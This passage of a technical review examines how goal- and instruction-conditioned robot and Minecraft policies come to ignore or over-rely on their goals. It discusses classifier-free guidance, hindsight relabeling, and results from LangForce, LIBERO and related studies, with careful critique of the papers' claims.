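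Even after this training, Lifshitz and colleagues report, the policy "often fails to follow its instruction" and behaves as VPT would without one. They corrected for this with classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation. During training, they blanked out the goal 10 percent of the time, so the same network also learned to act without one. At each step of a test, the network computes its scores for the possible actions (logits, which are log-probabilities up to a constant) both with and without the goal. The agent then acts on

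guided logits = (1 + λ) · L(o, z) − λ · L(o)

where L(o, z) are the logits given the observations o and the goal z, L(o) are the logits without the goal, and λ sets the strength of the guidance. In terms of probabilities, this is

guided π(a | o, z) ∝ π(a | o, z) · [π(a | o, z) / π(a | o)]^λ

The ratio in brackets is above 1 for actions that the goal makes more likely, and guidance raises their probability further. Eysenbach and colleagues' correction for averaging uses the same kind of ratio between an imitator that receives the goal as input and one that doesn't.

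Suppose a network at the fork responds only weakly to its goal. With the door on the right, it turns left 20 percent of the time when told "left end" and 5 percent of the time when given no goal. Guidance with λ = 1 raises the 20 percent to 54 percent, and λ = 5 raises it to 99.8 percent. But guidance can only amplify a response to the goal that the network already has. If the network turns left 5 percent of the time in both cases, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and guidance has no effect at any λ.

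Guidance can also help a policy that has fitted its data perfectly. At the chute, which drops the agent at either end by chance, an exact imitator told "left end" turns left only 10 percent of the time. Each unit of λ doubles the odds of turning left rather than taking the chute, so λ = 6 gives 88 percent. The success of guidance in Minecraft therefore doesn't show why the unguided policy followed its goals so weakly. The network may have learned the goals poorly, or the players may often have reached the labeled outcomes by doing what they would have done anyway.

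The guided agent collected 7.5 times as much dirt and 15 times as much wood as the same agent with λ = 0. Lifshitz and colleagues describe this as an improvement "by orders of magnitude", although a factor of 15 is only slightly more than one order of magnitude. Performance peaked at λ between about 5 and 7 and fell at higher values.

The amount of dirt the agent collected also depended on the instruction, which is good evidence that it used its goal. It collected an average of 0.7 pieces when told "break a flower", 2.7 when told "collect seeds", and 9.2 when told "get dirt". A longer instruction that repeated the request for dirt in several ways raised the average to 26.7. Across 11 tasks with video goals, the agent usually came closest to a goal when it had been given that goal. It did confuse two pairs of similar goals, digging with getting dirt and swimming with going underwater.

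The agent seems to have learned goals sooner when they matched its habits. The distance it travelled on command improved little after 20 million training frames, which Lifshitz and colleagues attribute to VPT's existing tendency to run around and explore. Wood and dirt collection stayed roughly level until about 60 million frames and then rose quickly. Testing only the travel command before then would have given a misleading picture of how well the agent followed instructions in general.

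### Hindsight instructions and their alternatives

Later work has largely replaced goal images with sentences. A vision-language-action model starts from a network trained on images and text, and learns to output robot movements from a camera image and an instruction. When recordings lack instructions, another model can relabel them in hindsight by writing the instructions afterwards.

Glossop and colleagues added hindsight instructions to existing recordings of robots driving through buildings and outdoors. For each recording, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a commercial vision-language model, wrote instructions that the robot could have been following. Filtering left 65,000 instructions for 16,000 trajectories. The researchers trained one policy on these instructions alone and another on the same instructions plus 86,000 counterfactuals, which are synthetic movements for other possible instructions in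 the same scene.

In real-world trials with 27 instructions in three environments, the policy trained only on hindsight instructions drove competently but largely ignored the language. It could still succeed at "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions was enough to keep it between them. Adding the counterfactuals improved success by 27 percent. Glossop and colleagues also describe this as roughly double the success rate, so the increase is presumably 27 percentage points.

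Of the robot experiments, this one comes closest to showing the suspected fault, because the labels came from hindsight, the recordings were mostly generic driving, and the policy ignored its instruction. But inaccurate labels are another possible cause. Human judges rated only about 60 percent of the hindsight instructions as accurate, and the most common error was misdescribing how the robot moved relative to its surroundings. Wrong labels also reduce how much an imitator gains from using them, as the scrambled labels did at the fork. The counterfactual examples addressed both problems by adding new actions to each scene and generating each action from a command chosen to fit the instruction. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that the remedy works than about which problem made the policy ignore its instruction.

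Glossop and colleagues repeated the comparison with a robot arm, using the Bridge dataset, which already had task labels, so this experiment doesn't test their hindsight labels. When the table held only the objects for the task, the policies with and without counterfactuals did about equally well. When it also held other objects, the ordinary policy often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting something in the pot or on the cloth, and the policy with counterfactuals succeeded twice as often.

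### Robots that can manage without the instruction

*LangForce* describes a different source of the same problem. Operators often repeat an assigned task in a fixed scene, so a cabinet in view nearly always comes with the instruction to open it. Because the task is assigned, the instruction is a commanded goal rather than a hindsight label. To find out how much the instruction mattered, the researchers trained a policy with it hidden and compared that policy with the ordinary version on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The table gives success rates in percent.

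| LIBERO test set | Tasks per scene | Instruction hidden | Instruction given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | One | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | One | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | One | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | Several | 9.8 | 97.4 |

On RoboCasa, a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the scores were 44.6 percent with the instruction hidden and 47.8 percent with it shown, so high scores on such tests are not evidence that a robot follows instructions.

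The LIBERO results show that a policy can succeed without the instruction on three of the test sets. They don't show that the ordinary policy ignores it, so they don't support the conclusion in *LangForce* that standard models often ignore language. On the Goal set, where the scene doesn't determine the task, the ordinary policy scored 97.4 percent and must have used the instruction. Its training data included several tasks for the same scene, which made the instruction useful for predicting the right actions.

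The evidence from real recordings is also mixed. On two large robot datasets, the policy without instructions had a training loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary policy. *LangForce* calls these losses comparable, though the first is more than 60 percent higher. In simulated tests that looked different from the training data, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded, while an ordinary policy of the same design averaged 55.2 percent. If the ordinary policy had ignored language completely, it should have done about as badly.

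*APT* gives a theoretical reason to expect the problem anyway. When the image nearly determines the instruction, a policy that doesn't use language can fit the data almost as well as one that does. *APT* argues that training from a randomly initialised action network will favour the policy without language because it is also simpler. This is a claim about how networks learn, and the small difference in loss doesn't prove it.

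The LIBERO and RoboCasa comparisons didn't use hindsight labels, so applying their findings to such labels is an inference from the probability argument. If a skilled operator always completes the assigned task, relabeling with the final outcome changes nothing, as with the obedient policy at the fork, and the goals stay as strongly correlated with the scene as before. Goals taken from the middle of the recording could still vary, and so could the outcomes of mistakes or undirected play.

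*LangForce* uses a remedy similar to guidance, but applies it during training. One branch of its model predicts the action from the image alone, and another predicts it from the image and the instruction. An added training term rewards the model when its representation of the action makes the instruction easier to guess than the image alone does. This term targets the log of the ratio that guidance amplifies. In the simulated tests that looked different from the training data, the method raised average success from 55.2 to 66.5 percent.

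*LA4VLA* (2026) instead trains its policy to predict actions from the instruction and the robot's joint positions before training it to use images. This order is meant to keep the many images per instruction from dominating training.

A policy can also rely on the instruction too much. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six vision-language-action models by changing the request in an unchanged scene and by moving the requested object. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, tended to reach for the same place whatever the request, as a goal-blind policy would. Two others, π0 and π0.5, changed direction with the request but went to where the requested object had been during training, even after someone had moved it. They resemble the small networks that learned to go right for goal 4 from every state. Such a policy responds to a goal swap but misses an object that has moved. Pretraining without images could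 conceivably strengthen that habit.

π0.5's arm mostly went to the object's old position, even though the model had found the object. The part of the network that processes the object's name attended to the new position. By blocking different connections inside the model, the researchers traced the error to a direct path from the instruction to the action. Another path carried the object's true position and influenced the movement, but the direct path usually overrode it. They propose strengthening the path that carries the position and suppressing the direct one, which would correct the reach without making the robot less responsive to its instructions.
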